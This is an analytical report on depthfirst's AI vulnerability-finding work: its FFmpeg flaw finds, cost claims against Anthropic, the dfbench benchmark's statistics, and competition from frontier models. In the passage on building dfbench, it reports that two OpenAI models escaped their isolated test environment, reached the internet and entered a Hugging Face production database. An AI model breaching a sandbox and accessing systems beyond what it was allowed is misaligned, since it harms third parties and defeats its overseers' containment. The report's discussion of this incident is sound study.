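| CVE-2026-39217 | Decoder for the VP9 video format | 2025 |
| CVE-2026-39218 | Reader for the DASH streaming format | 2017 |

Five of these nine flaws dated from 2012 or earlier, and the oldest was 23 years old. Two were only about a year old, so even if a search in 2024 had found every flaw in the code, new ones would have appeared soon after.

The most serious of the flaws without CVE numbers is in code for AV1, a video format from 2018, so HEAL Security cannot be right that all of them had been dormant for more than 15 years. depthfirst showed that a malicious video stream could use this flaw to redirect what FFmpeg executes, a large step towards running an attacker's own code. VPN Central's *21 FFmpeg zero-days expose media systems to remote code execution risk* found no confirmed attacks using any of the 21 flaws.

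Some accounts give the number of flaws as 12, the figure depthfirst announced on 12 May, when FFmpeg had accepted its reports but had not yet made the flaws public. The company withheld the details until June, and by then the total had risen to 21. At least one of the extra flaws was probably found after the May announcement, since depthfirst mentioned code dating back to 2009 in May and a flaw from 2003 in June.

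But the reported cost stayed at $1,000, or about $83 per flaw for the 12 counted in May and $48 for the 21 counted in June. If depthfirst ran more scans between the two announcements, the total should have risen, unless those scans were very cheap or the figure is only a rough estimate. If one scan produced all 21, the company may have needed more time to confirm the last nine.

### $1,000 against $10,000

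depthfirst contrasted its $1,000 with the roughly $10,000 that Anthropic reported for its own search of FFmpeg. Both figures are for computing. Anthropic's paid for several hundred scans with Mythos Preview, which at 300 scans would be about $33 each. Neither figure includes the engineers who built the systems or the people who checked and reported the results. Anthropic, for example, had outside security firms examine its findings and send them to FFmpeg.

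A fair comparison would also need the number of flaws each search found, and Anthropic's number was not public in May. FFmpeg 8.1 fixed three of Anthropic's findings, but Anthropic had others that it had not yet made public. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* documents a serious flaw in an audio decoder that Mythos Preview had found by 26 March. FFmpeg's maintainers received the report on 28 May and released a fix on 9 June. Anthropic did not publish the finding until 17 August. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SC8JK49A · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* describes another, in a video decoder. Anthropic does not say whether either came from the $10,000 search.

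This delay also weakens depthfirst's claim that Mythos Preview had overlooked the 12 flaws depthfirst found. depthfirst could know that nobody had fixed them, but not whether Mythos Preview had already found some that were still in Anthropic's queue. depthfirst may still be right, since none of Anthropic's published findings is known to match any of the 12.

Even if every flaw was new, the order of the searches matters. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and two equally good systems each find a random 20% of those present. The first finds 20, and the developers fix them. The second then finds 16 of the remaining 80. Its maker can truthfully say that the first system missed all 16, but the first system's maker could have made the same claim if the order had been reversed.

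depthfirst probably faced a harder task than Anthropic had, because earlier searches tend to remove the flaws that are easiest to find. But the published results of Google and Anthropic also showed which kinds of code were worth searching. To find out whether depthfirst's system or Anthropic's is better, someone would have to run both on the same version of FFmpeg with the same budget and count false alarms as well as real flaws.

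A list of flaws that a competitor overlooked proves little, because a later search can find more. AISLE, which also sells AI for finding vulnerabilities, reported 21 more valid problems in FFmpeg after depthfirst's search, six of them with CVE numbers. Those six were in different parts of the program from depthfirst's nine. AISLE could now claim that depthfirst had missed these problems, just as depthfirst had claimed that Anthropic missed flaws. Similarly, AISLE reported six new CVEs in curl in June, after Mythos Preview had found one minor flaw there.

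depthfirst also chose which result to publicise. In May it was analysing at least 14 other open-source projects, including Linux, OpenSSH and SQLite, and it did not publish a cost per flaw for those. FFmpeg may have been an unusually good case. Still, 21 confirmed and previously unknown flaws for about $1,000 is a strong result by any standard, whether or not it beats Anthropic's.

### Which models found the flaws

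In its June post, depthfirst wrote that it had no access to Mythos Preview and wanted to see how far it could get with "the models that are available to us". The May announcement called them "previous-generation models" but did not name them, and neither did the June post. They were more likely older general-purpose models than depthfirst's own dfs-mini1, because the company would have had good reason to say so if a model it had trained had outdone Anthropic's.

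Those models could find such flaws. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SJ7ZVBQB · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* credits an FFmpeg vulnerability to Claude Opus 4.6, which had almost always failed to exploit the Firefox flaws. This fits Epoch's view that AI was already good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview.

depthfirst itself credited the harness. Qasim Mithani said in May that the company could use progress in general-purpose models to train its own, but that "the major advantage comes from the full system around them". The emphasis had changed since March, when the company argued that the winners in security would be those that trained their own models. The two positions are compatible, since a company can benefit from both. But the FFmpeg result supports only the one about the harness.

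According to the June post, the harness works much as the product does on a customer's code. It traces hostile input through the program, tests several suspected flaws in parallel, and reports a flaw only after triggering it.

As with CyberGym, depthfirst left out a simple comparison, which was to give the same models a basic harness and $1,000 to spend on the same version of FFmpeg. If that run had found three flaws, the harness would deserve most of the credit, but if it had found 18, the models would. AISLE promotes its product with the same argument, that the system matters more than the model, so a good harness may not set depthfirst apart for long.

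depthfirst went further on its web page for the open-source programme it launched in May, and said it could achieve results comparable to those of the most advanced models at a fraction of the cost. The FFmpeg work supports this for discovery at most. Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in building exploits, which the comparison did not test.

### The Open Defense Initiative

depthfirst announced the 12 FFmpeg flaws together with this programme, the Open Defense Initiative, which offers open-source projects up to $5 million in credits for its platform. The company argued that attackers would soon have AI as capable as Mythos Preview without any safeguards, and that maintainers needed similar tools first.

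The credits cost depthfirst only the computing that projects use, and an offer of "up to" $5 million sets no minimum. If other projects cost as much to scan as FFmpeg, $5 million would cover 5,000 scans at cost, though fewer at the prices depthfirst charges. The sum is a twentieth of what Anthropic offered through Project Glasswing, but it is a considerable promise for a company that had raised $120 million in total.

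depthfirst's *Open Defense Initiative* sets out the terms. A project must be part of critical infrastructure, of widely sold products, or of so much other software that a flaw in it would require a coordinated response. depthfirst accepts projects on a rolling basis, as capacity allows.

It also checks who is applying, because a tool that finds unknown flaws in FFmpeg would be just as useful to an attacker. Applicants must show that they belong to the project, for example with an email address that matches their signed contributions, and must confirm the application in public. They also need authority to approve code changes, or permission from someone who has it, and depthfirst asks a second maintainer to vouch for them. That last condition is sensible for a large project, but many important libraries have only one maintainer, who could not meet it.

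depthfirst said that FFmpeg had signed up by the launch, along with Kata Containers, which isolates programs from one another, and the network software Envoy. It did not say how many others had joined or how much credit any project had received.

The only maintainer depthfirst quoted was Trustin Lee, founder of the networking libraries Netty and Armeria, who called such a partner "exactly what the community needs right now". depthfirst was analysing both libraries at the time. FFmpeg's maintainers had publicly thanked Anthropic in April for sending working patches. Their response to depthfirst is known mainly from the company, which says they applied patches its platform wrote for all 12 flaws. This is the best evidence so far that the product's repair step works, since the maintainers had no commercial reason to accept bad code.

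FFmpeg's volunteers also had reason to be wary of such reports. The project's security page warns of a surge in false reports generated by AI, and asks for careful verification and test cases that are easy to run. depthfirst's reports included such test cases and, for at least the first 12 flaws, fixes, which left the volunteers with less work.

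## July and August 2026: the dfs-large1 model and the company's own benchmark

depthfirst did not credit its own models with the flaws it found in NGINX and FFmpeg. On 30 July 2026 it launched a second security model, dfs-large1. Twenty days later it published dfbench, a benchmark that ranks dfs-large1 alongside models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. dfbench makes a serious attempt to measure false alarms, which CyberGym and EVMbench ignore, but the company that built it also sells one of the systems in the ranking.

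### What depthfirst has said about dfs-large1

In its account of dfbench, depthfirst does not say which base model dfs-large1 started from, how large it is or what the company trained it on. Without the base model's name, outsiders cannot compare the model before and after depthfirst's training, a comparison that was also missing for dfs-mini1.

depthfirst's *Why Defenders Can’t Bet on One Model*, written after the FFmpeg search, explains why the company wants models of its own. A leading cybersecurity model, which the post does not name, had first gone only to selected organisations. It then behaved differently depending on who was using it, and finally export controls cut off access. A security team that depended on this model could have lost it overnight. depthfirst says that its post-training work gives verified customers direct access to "frontier cybersecurity intelligence" after an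 identity check, though it doesn't mention dfs-large1 by name.

In the same post, depthfirst says its harness sends each task to the model that suits it best, and that no single model, "including ours", will always be the best. The company's own models were central to its case in March, but by the summer they had become one option among several and a form of insurance. On this view, dfs-large1 can be worthwhile without leading every ranking if it is the best or cheapest choice for some tasks.

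The published scores are hard to use. At launch, depthfirst tested dfs-large1 on part of dfbench's detection task. It then expanded the test to more kinds of software and vulnerability, so the launch scores differ from the August ones. depthfirst presents the August results as points on a chart of recall (axis labelled from 20% to 70%) against cost per task ($0.30 to $100), and its written discussion gives no exact recall or cost for any model.

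That discussion describes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna as strong at detection, and calls Luna "incredibly cheap for its quality". It presents xAI's Grok 4.5 as a compromise between performance and cost. Surprisingly, it does not mention dfs-large1, which had launched three weeks earlier. By late November the chart had grown to 20 models, including the newer GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

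### How depthfirst built dfbench

depthfirst wanted a replacement for CyberGym's saturated standard task, and one that tested defence. Other laboratories were moving towards harder tests of attack, with risks of their own. In July, two OpenAI models taking an exploitation test found a vulnerability in their isolated test environment, reached the internet and got into a production database at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Ubl and Dodds (2026), in *DeepsecBench*, describe the incident while introducing a similar benchmark from Vercel, a web hosting company. depthfirst drew the lesson that defenders must find such flaws first.

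dfbench contains 253 examples with 910 known vulnerabilities, or 3.6 per example. An example is a code repository at a particular point in its history, sometimes together with related repositories. All the flaws come from public disclosures in open-source projects, and depthfirst's security researchers reviewed every example before adding it. The code is much larger than a typical test exercise. The median repository has 2,169 files, and 15% of the examples involve more than 10,000.

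The vulnerable code is in 17 programming languages and covers web applications, low-level software and smart contracts. By depthfirst's count, 57% of the flaws require an agent to connect at least three parts of a system, so an agent that examines each file separately would struggle to find them.

The test examples are private, to keep developers from optimising for them as depthfirst believes they did for CyberGym. But the underlying vulnerabilities are public, so a model's training data may include information about them. To stop agents from looking up answers during the test, depthfirst disables network access, deletes the code's later history and removes references to the fixes.

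To check for memorised answers, depthfirst also ran every example on frontier models. It removed any example in which an agent cited a CVE number directly or named a flaw without opening the file that caused it. This catches the obvious cases, but a model that half remembered a flaw, went straight to the right file and then described the problem from the code would pass the check.

### Detection, validation and re-checking

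In the detection task, an agent audits the code and is scored on recall. depthfirst chose code with several flaws because a defender has to fix them all to keep out an attacker, who needs only one.

One example is a flaw in Rancher, software for managing clusters of servers, that spans three repositories. The first exposes a web address for changing login settings and doesn't require visitors to log in. The second leaves changes through that address enabled. In the third, the function that should make the change calls itself until the program crashes. Anyone on the internet could therefore bring down the management service with one request, but no single repository shows the whole problem. dfbench gives the agent all three and counts the result as one flaw.

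The validation task measures precision on 27 of the detection examples. Suppose one example is the invoice service with its missing ownership check, and an agent reports the missing check, two other problems in the same file, and a fourth problem elsewhere. If the two other problems in that file aren't real, the agent's precision is one in three. dfbench ignores the fourth report because depthfirst has no reliable way to judge it.

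The last task, which depthfirst calls differential analysis, tests whether an agent can keep its findings up to date as the code changes. The task is meant to address the cost of repeated full scans. Ubl and Dodds estimate that one full scan of a production codebase with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting would cost over $5,000, so weekly scans would cost more than $260,000 a year. An agent that uses the results of its last scan could skip most of that work.

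depthfirst illustrates the task with a codebase that has three known flaws. An agent receives this list and a later version of the code, in which developers have fixed one flaw and introduced another.

| Flaw | Correct answer for the later version |
|---|---|
| A visitor can read files outside the permitted folder | Kept |
| The program unpacks untrusted data unsafely | Closed |
| A visitor can get around a permission check | Kept |
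| A flaw that was not on the first list | New |

The score is "macro recall", the average of the agent's recall on kept, closed and new flaws. An agent that got everything right except the closed flaw would score 100%, 0% and 100%, for an average of 67%, even though three of its four answers were correct. Averaging by group stops an agent from scoring well by repeating the old list.

The "new" group contains flaws that were not on depthfirst's list for the earlier version, but depthfirst does not check that they were absent from that version. The group therefore tests whether an agent can find unfamiliar flaws, but not whether it can tell which ones a recent change introduced.

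### Estimating precision without a complete list

To measure precision properly, a tester must know every flaw in the code or have a person check each report. Lists of known flaws are far from complete. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the company Echo gave three models the same harness and the same version of three widely used open-source projects. After Echo removed repeats, false alarms and unreachable problems, 121 potential issues remained. Only one of these was found by all three models, and 100 came from a single model.

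On those figures, each model found about 48 of the 121 issues on average. A benchmark that used one model's findings as its full list of real issues would typically miss about 73 others, and would penalise a second model for reporting them.

depthfirst's solution is to count reports only in places where another undiscovered flaw is unlikely. It reasons that a published vulnerability in a popular project draws other researchers and attackers to the same file. If nobody reports a further flaw there for nine months, and the file does not change, there is probably none left to find. It applies this to projects with at least 10,000 stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. The recent history of NGINX fits the reasoning, since a second serious overflow became public in the same component within days of the one depthfirst had found.

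The company supports the method with a formula:

Pr(E | no report by t) = 1 − (1 − π) / Pr(no report by t)

- E is the event that the file contains another vulnerability besides the known one.
- t is the number of days since developers fixed the known one.
- π is the probability of E at the start, before anyone has had time to look.
- Pr(no report by t) is the share of all such files in which nobody has reported another vulnerability by day t.

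The left-hand side is the risk that a file still contains a flaw after t days without a report. Suppose 100 of 1,000 files contain another flaw, so π is 0.1, and people find 80 of the 100 in the first year. The other 920 files have had no report, so Pr(no report by t) is 0.92. Of those 920, 900 are clean and 20 still contain a flaw. The remaining risk is 20 in 920, or about 2.2%, and the formula gives the same answer, 1 − 0.9/0.92.

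depthfirst estimated the quiet share from public records. It collected 11,965 known vulnerabilities, each from a different repository, and found 425 cases in which someone later reported another flaw in the same file. It counted only flaws that were already in the code when developers fixed the first one, which it judged from the history of the affected lines.

Some of these files had years of records and others only months. depthfirst therefore used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method in medical statistics for handling patients who leave a study at different times. If 1,000 files are still under observation and without a report on day 100, and 5 of them get one that day, the estimated share of files without a report falls by 0.5%. A file whose records ended on day 90 is left out of the day 100 calculation, so it isn't counted as having gone 100 days without a report.

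### Why π does matter

π can't be determined from these records, because a file with a flaw that nobody ever finds looks exactly like a clean file. depthfirst set π to 0.1, which it considered conservative, and wrote that the actual value doesn't matter because any value would show the same "directional effect". The risk does fall as quiet time passes, whatever π is, but the level of the remaining risk depends heavily on π, as the example with a quiet share of 92% shows.

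| Assumed π | Remaining risk per file | Files with a hidden flaw among 27, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 2.2% | 0.6 |
| 15% | 7.6% | 2.1 |
| 20% | 13.0% | 3.5 |
| 30% | 23.9% | 6.5 |

π must be at least 8%, because people have already found second flaws in 8% of the files. A lower value would make the formula return a negative number. The records don't set a maximum, and if π were actually 20%, the remaining risk would be six times as high as under depthfirst's assumption.

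The problem is clearest on the first day, at t = 0. Nobody has had time to report anything, so Pr(no report by t) is 1 and the formula returns π. Every curve should therefore start at the value depthfirst chose for π, which is 0.1, or 10%.

The published curves start at different values, near 8% for popular projects and near 4.4% for all projects together, according to the description printed with depthfirst's chart. If the chart leaves out the first days or weeks, when researchers often publish several flaws from the same search, the formula implies that people had found second flaws in 2.2% of the files in popular projects and 5.9% of the files overall before the curves begin. That would mean people search popular projects more slowly, the opposite of depthfirst's premise. If the curves begin on day zero, depthfirst must have used two values of π, although its method requires the same value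 for popular and unpopular projects.

The chart's description also conflicts with the appendix. According to the appendix, the risk in popular projects drops below that in others after about six months. In the description, the risk levels off between 1.4% and 2.2% for popular projects and near 1% for all projects together, so the popular ones remain riskier. The description may belong to an earlier version of the chart, because its cutoff for popularity is 20,000 stars, while the rest of the announcement uses 10,000. The description also says the risk falls below 2% only after roughly 500 days, whereas depthfirst's threshold is nine months, or about 270 days.

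depthfirst acknowledges another weakness, which is that search effort changes over time. The records mostly show how quickly people found flaws in the past, and AI agents now search more code. This could work in either direction. Nine quiet months in 2026 are stronger evidence than nine quiet months in 2020, because more capable tools have been looking. But agents also find flaws of a kind that earlier searchers overlooked for decades, as depthfirst had shown in FFmpeg.

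### The manual checks

A manual review that does not depend on π provides better support for the precision scores. A depthfirst researcher examined every report from the first few agent runs that was not on the list of known flaws. The researcher traced the supposed attack through the code, worked out what an attacker could control, and checked whether the attack was possible in a supported use of the software. Finally, the researcher compared the report with the project's documentation and security policy, which may state, for example, that administrators are trusted.

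This review changed the measured precision by less than 5%, and further rounds turned up no more real vulnerabilities. It also found duplicates, mistakes by the automatic grader and incorrect original labels. This kind of check is enough to measure precision, because depthfirst only needs to judge the agents' reports correctly. It doesn't need to prove that a file is clean, since a flaw that no agent reports can't affect any agent's precision.

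Newer models make this less certain. depthfirst says it reviewed the first few runs, but the chart now includes models that appeared months later. If one of them found a real flaw that every earlier agent had missed, as the strongest are most likely to do, the benchmark would count it as a false alarm until somebody checked.

The test also ignores reports outside the chosen file, which is a larger limitation. depthfirst calls its result a reasonable lower bound on precision, which is true only inside files known to contain a real flaw. Suppose an agent makes 30 reports on a repository, 2 of them in the chosen file. If 1 of those 2 is correct, dfbench records a precision of 50%. If only 4 of the other 28 are correct, a customer who reads all 30 reports will find 5 real flaws, a precision of 17%.

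### Stronger models and false alarms

depthfirst's main finding is that models with higher recall had lower precision. It gave every agent the same generous budget, and GPT-5.6 Sol used it to keep writing down possible flaws and returning to uncertain parts of the code. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash was one of the weaker models that stopped early and scored higher on precision. dfs-mini1 had also learned to report more and more flaws, but there the training reward was an obvious cause. dfbench shows a similar tendency in models that depthfirst had not trained.

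Semgrep's July 2026 test of the GPT-5.6 models supports this. On flaws of the invoice type, the GPT-5.6 models had more than twice the recall of GPT-5.5, but a smaller share of their reports was correct. Semgrep also agreed with depthfirst about Luna, which cost about a sixth as much per real flaw and had almost the same F1 score.

Results from Vercel's benchmark, DeepsecBench, suggest the opposite. The benchmark uses 50 files from one undisclosed open-source codebase and a list of 231 flaws judged by people. Ubl and Dodds report the median of three runs for each model. The last column below is the cost divided by the number of listed flaws the model found.

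| Model and reasoning setting | Recall | Precision | Cost | Cost per listed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 30.7% | 96.3% | $55.98 | $0.79 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | 28.1% | 88.0% | $127.93 | $1.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 22.9% | 81.2% | $24.59 | $0.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 21.2% | 94.3% | $17.95 | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 17.7% | 95.5% | $43.42 | $1.06 |
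| Grok 4.5, high | 13.0% | 77.8% | $5.60 | $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, medium | 9.5% | 80.0% | $10.74 | $0.49 |

In this test, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest recall and precision, well ahead of Gemini 3.6 Flash on both. It also found far more flaws than GPT-5.5 and was at least as precise. Luna looks like less of a bargain than in the other two tests, because Sol at its medium setting found nearly as many flaws for less money.

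The most likely reason for the disagreement about precision is who judges the extra reports. On DeepsecBench, another language model decides whether a finding outside the list is real. depthfirst says that the false reports it saw looked plausible from the vulnerable code alone, and that a person rejected them only after considering who could carry out the attack and what it would achieve. A language model could accept many of the same reports. If so, Sol's 96.3% is too high, and dfbench is closer to what a security team would experience. But the tests also used different code and harnesses, and nobody has published results from both grading methods on the same reports.

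Precision also has little effect on Vercel's ranking. Vercel combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 5PR / (4P + R), which favours recall, on the grounds that false alarms do not make code less secure. If GPT-5.6 Sol's precision fell by half, to about 48%, its score would drop only from 35.6 to about 33, still enough for first place, even though about half of its reports would be false alarms that engineers would have to check.

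depthfirst's other finding concerns reasoning time. In the re-checking task, models scored lower when they used settings that let them think for longer. They became worse at recognising that developers had fixed a flaw, because they examined the old problem at length and concluded that something must still be wrong. depthfirst connects this with the false alarms and sees both as excessive caution.

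In some cases the models might have been right to doubt a fix. dfbench treats a flaw as closed once developers have applied a fix, but developers' fixes can be incomplete, as some of the agents' repairs on CyberGym-E2E were. depthfirst does not say how often its researchers checked these doubts and found them justified.

Either kind of excessive caution takes up a customer's staff time. A scanner that keeps reopening repaired flaws makes engineers repeat work, and they may eventually stop reading its reports. depthfirst suggests better harnesses, more context and stronger reasoning as remedies. It also recommends its own editable threat model, a description of whom a system trusts and what an attacker could want from it. The company says the threat model steers agents much better but gives no measurements. It expects people to stay involved in finding and fixing flaws until agents improve.

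### A seller that grades its competitors

depthfirst chose the examples, wrote the rules, ran the tests and reviewed the disputed reports, and dfs-large1 is one of the entrants. None of this shows that the results are wrong. But each step involved decisions that could help one model, and outsiders cannot check them.

One such decision was to run every model in depthfirst's own harness unless stated otherwise. Using one harness means that differences in the scores come from the models and not from the software around them. However, it would favour dfs-large1 if depthfirst had trained that model in the same harness, as it did with dfs-mini1, because the rivals would be using unfamiliar tools and instructions. Running each rival in its maker's harness as well would show how much this matters.

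Keeping dfbench's examples private prevents other developers from training on them, but not depthfirst itself. The company calls the benchmark "held-out", which normally means that nobody trains on it, but does not explain how it kept the examples out of the training data for dfs-large1. For dfs-mini1, it had at least claimed "zero overlap" with EVMbench.

Even without training on a benchmark's examples, a company can gain an advantage over competitors who cannot run the test by testing on it repeatedly. With 910 flaws, a measured recall of 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, and more if flaws in the same repository tend to be found or missed together. If engineers tried ten equally good versions of a system and kept the top scorer, chance alone could raise its score by two or three points.

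Keeping a benchmark secret also makes its errors harder for outsiders to find. OpenZeppelin could read the audits behind EVMbench, which allowed it to show that four of the benchmark's vulnerabilities were not real. Nobody outside depthfirst can check dfbench this way, although the company's own review suggests that such mistakes occur. Vercel keeps its test secret for the same reason as depthfirst. It points out that a model reciting memorised fixes would find nearly all the flaws, whereas the best run on its test found 30.7%. That is good evidence against wholesale memorisation, but it does not show that the list of flaws is correct.

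The precision results are the least reliable because they rest on 27 examples. If an agent made 50 reports in the chosen files and 20 were correct, its precision would be 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 55%. A test like this can only distinguish between two models if their precision differs widely. The general pattern across many models is more reliable than any one model's score, and Semgrep's result makes that pattern more credible.

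depthfirst also has a reason to want accurate results. Its product chooses between models for each task, so a ranking that flattered dfs-large1 would lead the company to use the wrong model on its customers' code. Its praise for GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 suggests that it does not use the benchmark only to promote its own model. But the ranking that guides its engineers need not be the one that it publishes.

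Vercel and Semgrep also reached conclusions that favor what they sell. Vercel ranks no model of its own, but it ran all its tests through a gateway it sells, and it concludes that firms should use several models, which the gateway makes easy. Semgrep sells software that wraps around other companies' models and concludes that this software makes a substantial difference. The findings that deserve most trust are therefore those on which sellers with different interests agree, such as the low cost of Luna.

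An outside tester could remove much of the doubt by running dfbench under a confidentiality agreement. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, provided a template for this on 25 September when it launched a Cyber Index of how well agents find and fix vulnerabilities. The index combines three benchmarks, some contributed by partners, and Artificial Analysis publishes the results itself. The launch partners were Collinear AI, IBM, NVIDIA and Vercel, but not depthfirst.

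## Autumn 2026: competition from general-purpose models and free scanners

depthfirst raised its $80 million on the argument that models trained for security would beat general-purpose ones on cost and quality. Over the next eight months the general-purpose models improved quickly. Their makers also began to sell the kind of scan that depthfirst sells, and Anthropic started giving it to open-source projects for nothing.

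### A hardened network for $168

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended network. AISI then spent five months building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted weak path, so a model must find a way in that the builders did not plan.

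AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
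| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which had led Vercel's DeepsecBench in the summer, failed every time. The two newer models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

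The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, which would probably make the public versions refuse parts of the work. Nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and found that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports a score of 52% on evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, so a network with alert defenders might have been much harder to attack.

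AISI concluded that the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can build working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

Breaking into a network is a different job from auditing a customer's code, so Zero Energy does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra would beat dfs-large1 at depthfirst's own work. Irregular's individual challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities are closer to that work, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on them, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that it would offer the model to all paying ChatGPT customers and to developers who build on its models, so depthfirst and all its competitors can rent it.

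### 372 reports at one in the morning

On 10 October Anthropic announced OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects. A project applies, Anthropic scans its code with a Mythos model, and the maintainers receive the reports privately. The maintainers are then responsible for reviewing, fixing, testing and publishing.

*Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes the service in detail. pancake is the pseudonym of the maintainer of radare2, a toolkit for taking compiled programs apart. radare2 has more than a million lines of code, and he maintains it mostly alone, as a hobby. He had an AI agent fill in Anthropic's application form, and two weeks later he received 372 reports, with inputs that trigger the flaws, crash logs, explanations and proposed patches. He says he could test every report and found no false positives.

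If he did test all 372, the true share of false alarms on this code is probably below 1%. That is far better than Claude Code did in Semgrep's 2025 test or Mythos Preview did on curl in the spring. Curl's maintainers may be stricter about what they call a vulnerability, which could explain part of the difference from the curl result.

radare2 was not neglected code, however. pancake had for years used static analysis, fuzzing and the sanitizers that catch memory errors. He had also had early access to Daybreak, OpenAI's own security offering, and had fixed all the bugs by early in the year. He took the 372 new reports as a sign that Mythos found far more. That comparison has the same weakness as depthfirst's claim about FFmpeg, because the second search used a newer model, and the code had changed in the meantime.

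Many of the reports described flaws other than crashes. One concerned a radare2 tool that applies patch files. The tool has a sandbox option to restrict what those files can do, but a hostile file could still run shell commands. depthfirst says its main advantage over older tools is finding flaws like this, which cause no crash and match no simple rule, but a general-purpose model with a good harness now finds them too.

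pancake gave much of the credit to that harness, which builds the program with sanitizers, runs it, creates the triggering inputs and verifies each finding. He thought his own prompt had helped as well, by directing the model to obscure parts of the code. This agrees with depthfirst's statement in May that the system around the model matters most. But Anthropic now has such a system of its own, along with models that depthfirst cannot freely use.

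The reports were precise but incomplete. When pancake had his own agents look for the same mistakes elsewhere in the code, one report could lead to four more bugs, and the list grew to about 1,500 findings. That total includes duplicates and problems that would need a broader redesign.

The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many widely used open-source projects, had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes Mythos-based scans of two projects as specific and well-reasoned enough to be valuable. Anthropic's donation paid for some of the work that followed, so the foundation is not neutral.

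A free scanner for open-source code competes with the Open Defense Initiative, through which depthfirst offers maintainers up to $5 million in credits. In August Anthropic set up a fund of $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. If Anthropic is sending maintainers hundreds of reports at a time, depthfirst will also find it harder to win attention with discoveries like those in NGINX and FFmpeg. The free scanner does not directly take away depthfirst's paying customers, because firms such as ClickUp and Lovable need scans of their own private code.

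### The paid version

Anthropic sells Claude Security for scanning private code. In August it moved the product's scans to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. SecurityWeek reported that the product was then in public beta for Claude Enterprise customers. They see a list of findings, each with a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix, but do not get access to the model itself.

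Anthropic's *Claude Security* advertises scheduled scans, automatic delivery of new findings to a team's existing tools, and patches ready for review. depthfirst sells much the same. This overlap makes continuous coverage and a close fit with the way a company already works weaker reasons to choose a specialist.

The depth of its connection to a customer's systems may still set depthfirst apart, since its product attacks the running application and lets the customer describe who should be able to see what. pancake's experience suggests that such context helps, though he supplied it in a prompt, which any product can accept. Nobody has published a test of depthfirst and Claude Security on the same private code.

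### Starting half a year behind

depthfirst built its security model, dfs-mini1, from an open-weight model. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, estimated that the strongest open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the gap was four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. October's higher estimate is based on different tests and models, so it does not mean that the gap had widened again.

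Suppose depthfirst takes the best open-weight model on the day of its release, when it is six and a half months behind the closed models, and needs three months to train, test and deploy its own version. If the closed models keep advancing at the same pace, the base model will be nine and a half months behind at deployment. Depthfirst's training must make up that whole gap before the company has any lead in quality. Anthropic's best score on CyberGym rose from about 28% to 83% between autumn 2025 and April 2026, which is less than nine and a half months.

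Specialised training can still help that much on a narrow task, as it did for the small VULPO model. The gap also need not grow, because a company can repeat its training on each new open-weight release. That company would then depend on others to keep releasing strong models, and its rivals could download the same ones. Any lasting advantage would have to come from the training data, the training method or the harness.

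depthfirst has not published enough about dfs-large1 to show whether that model made up the gap.

### Price, access and a choice of models

Cost is the part of depthfirst's argument that has held up best. In AISI's comparison of open and closed models, a 100-million-token test run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A customer that used that many tokens to scan its code every night would spend about $31,000 a year at the Opus price, $17,000 with GLM-5.2 and $430 with DeepSeek. At the lowest price, a company could afford to scan after every change and run each scan several times.

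But DeepSeek V4-Pro is a general-purpose model, and anyone can use it at that price. The saving comes from choosing a cheap open-weight model, which depthfirst could do without training anything. Training is worthwhile only if the trained model finds more real flaws than the untrained one at a similar price, or the same number for less.

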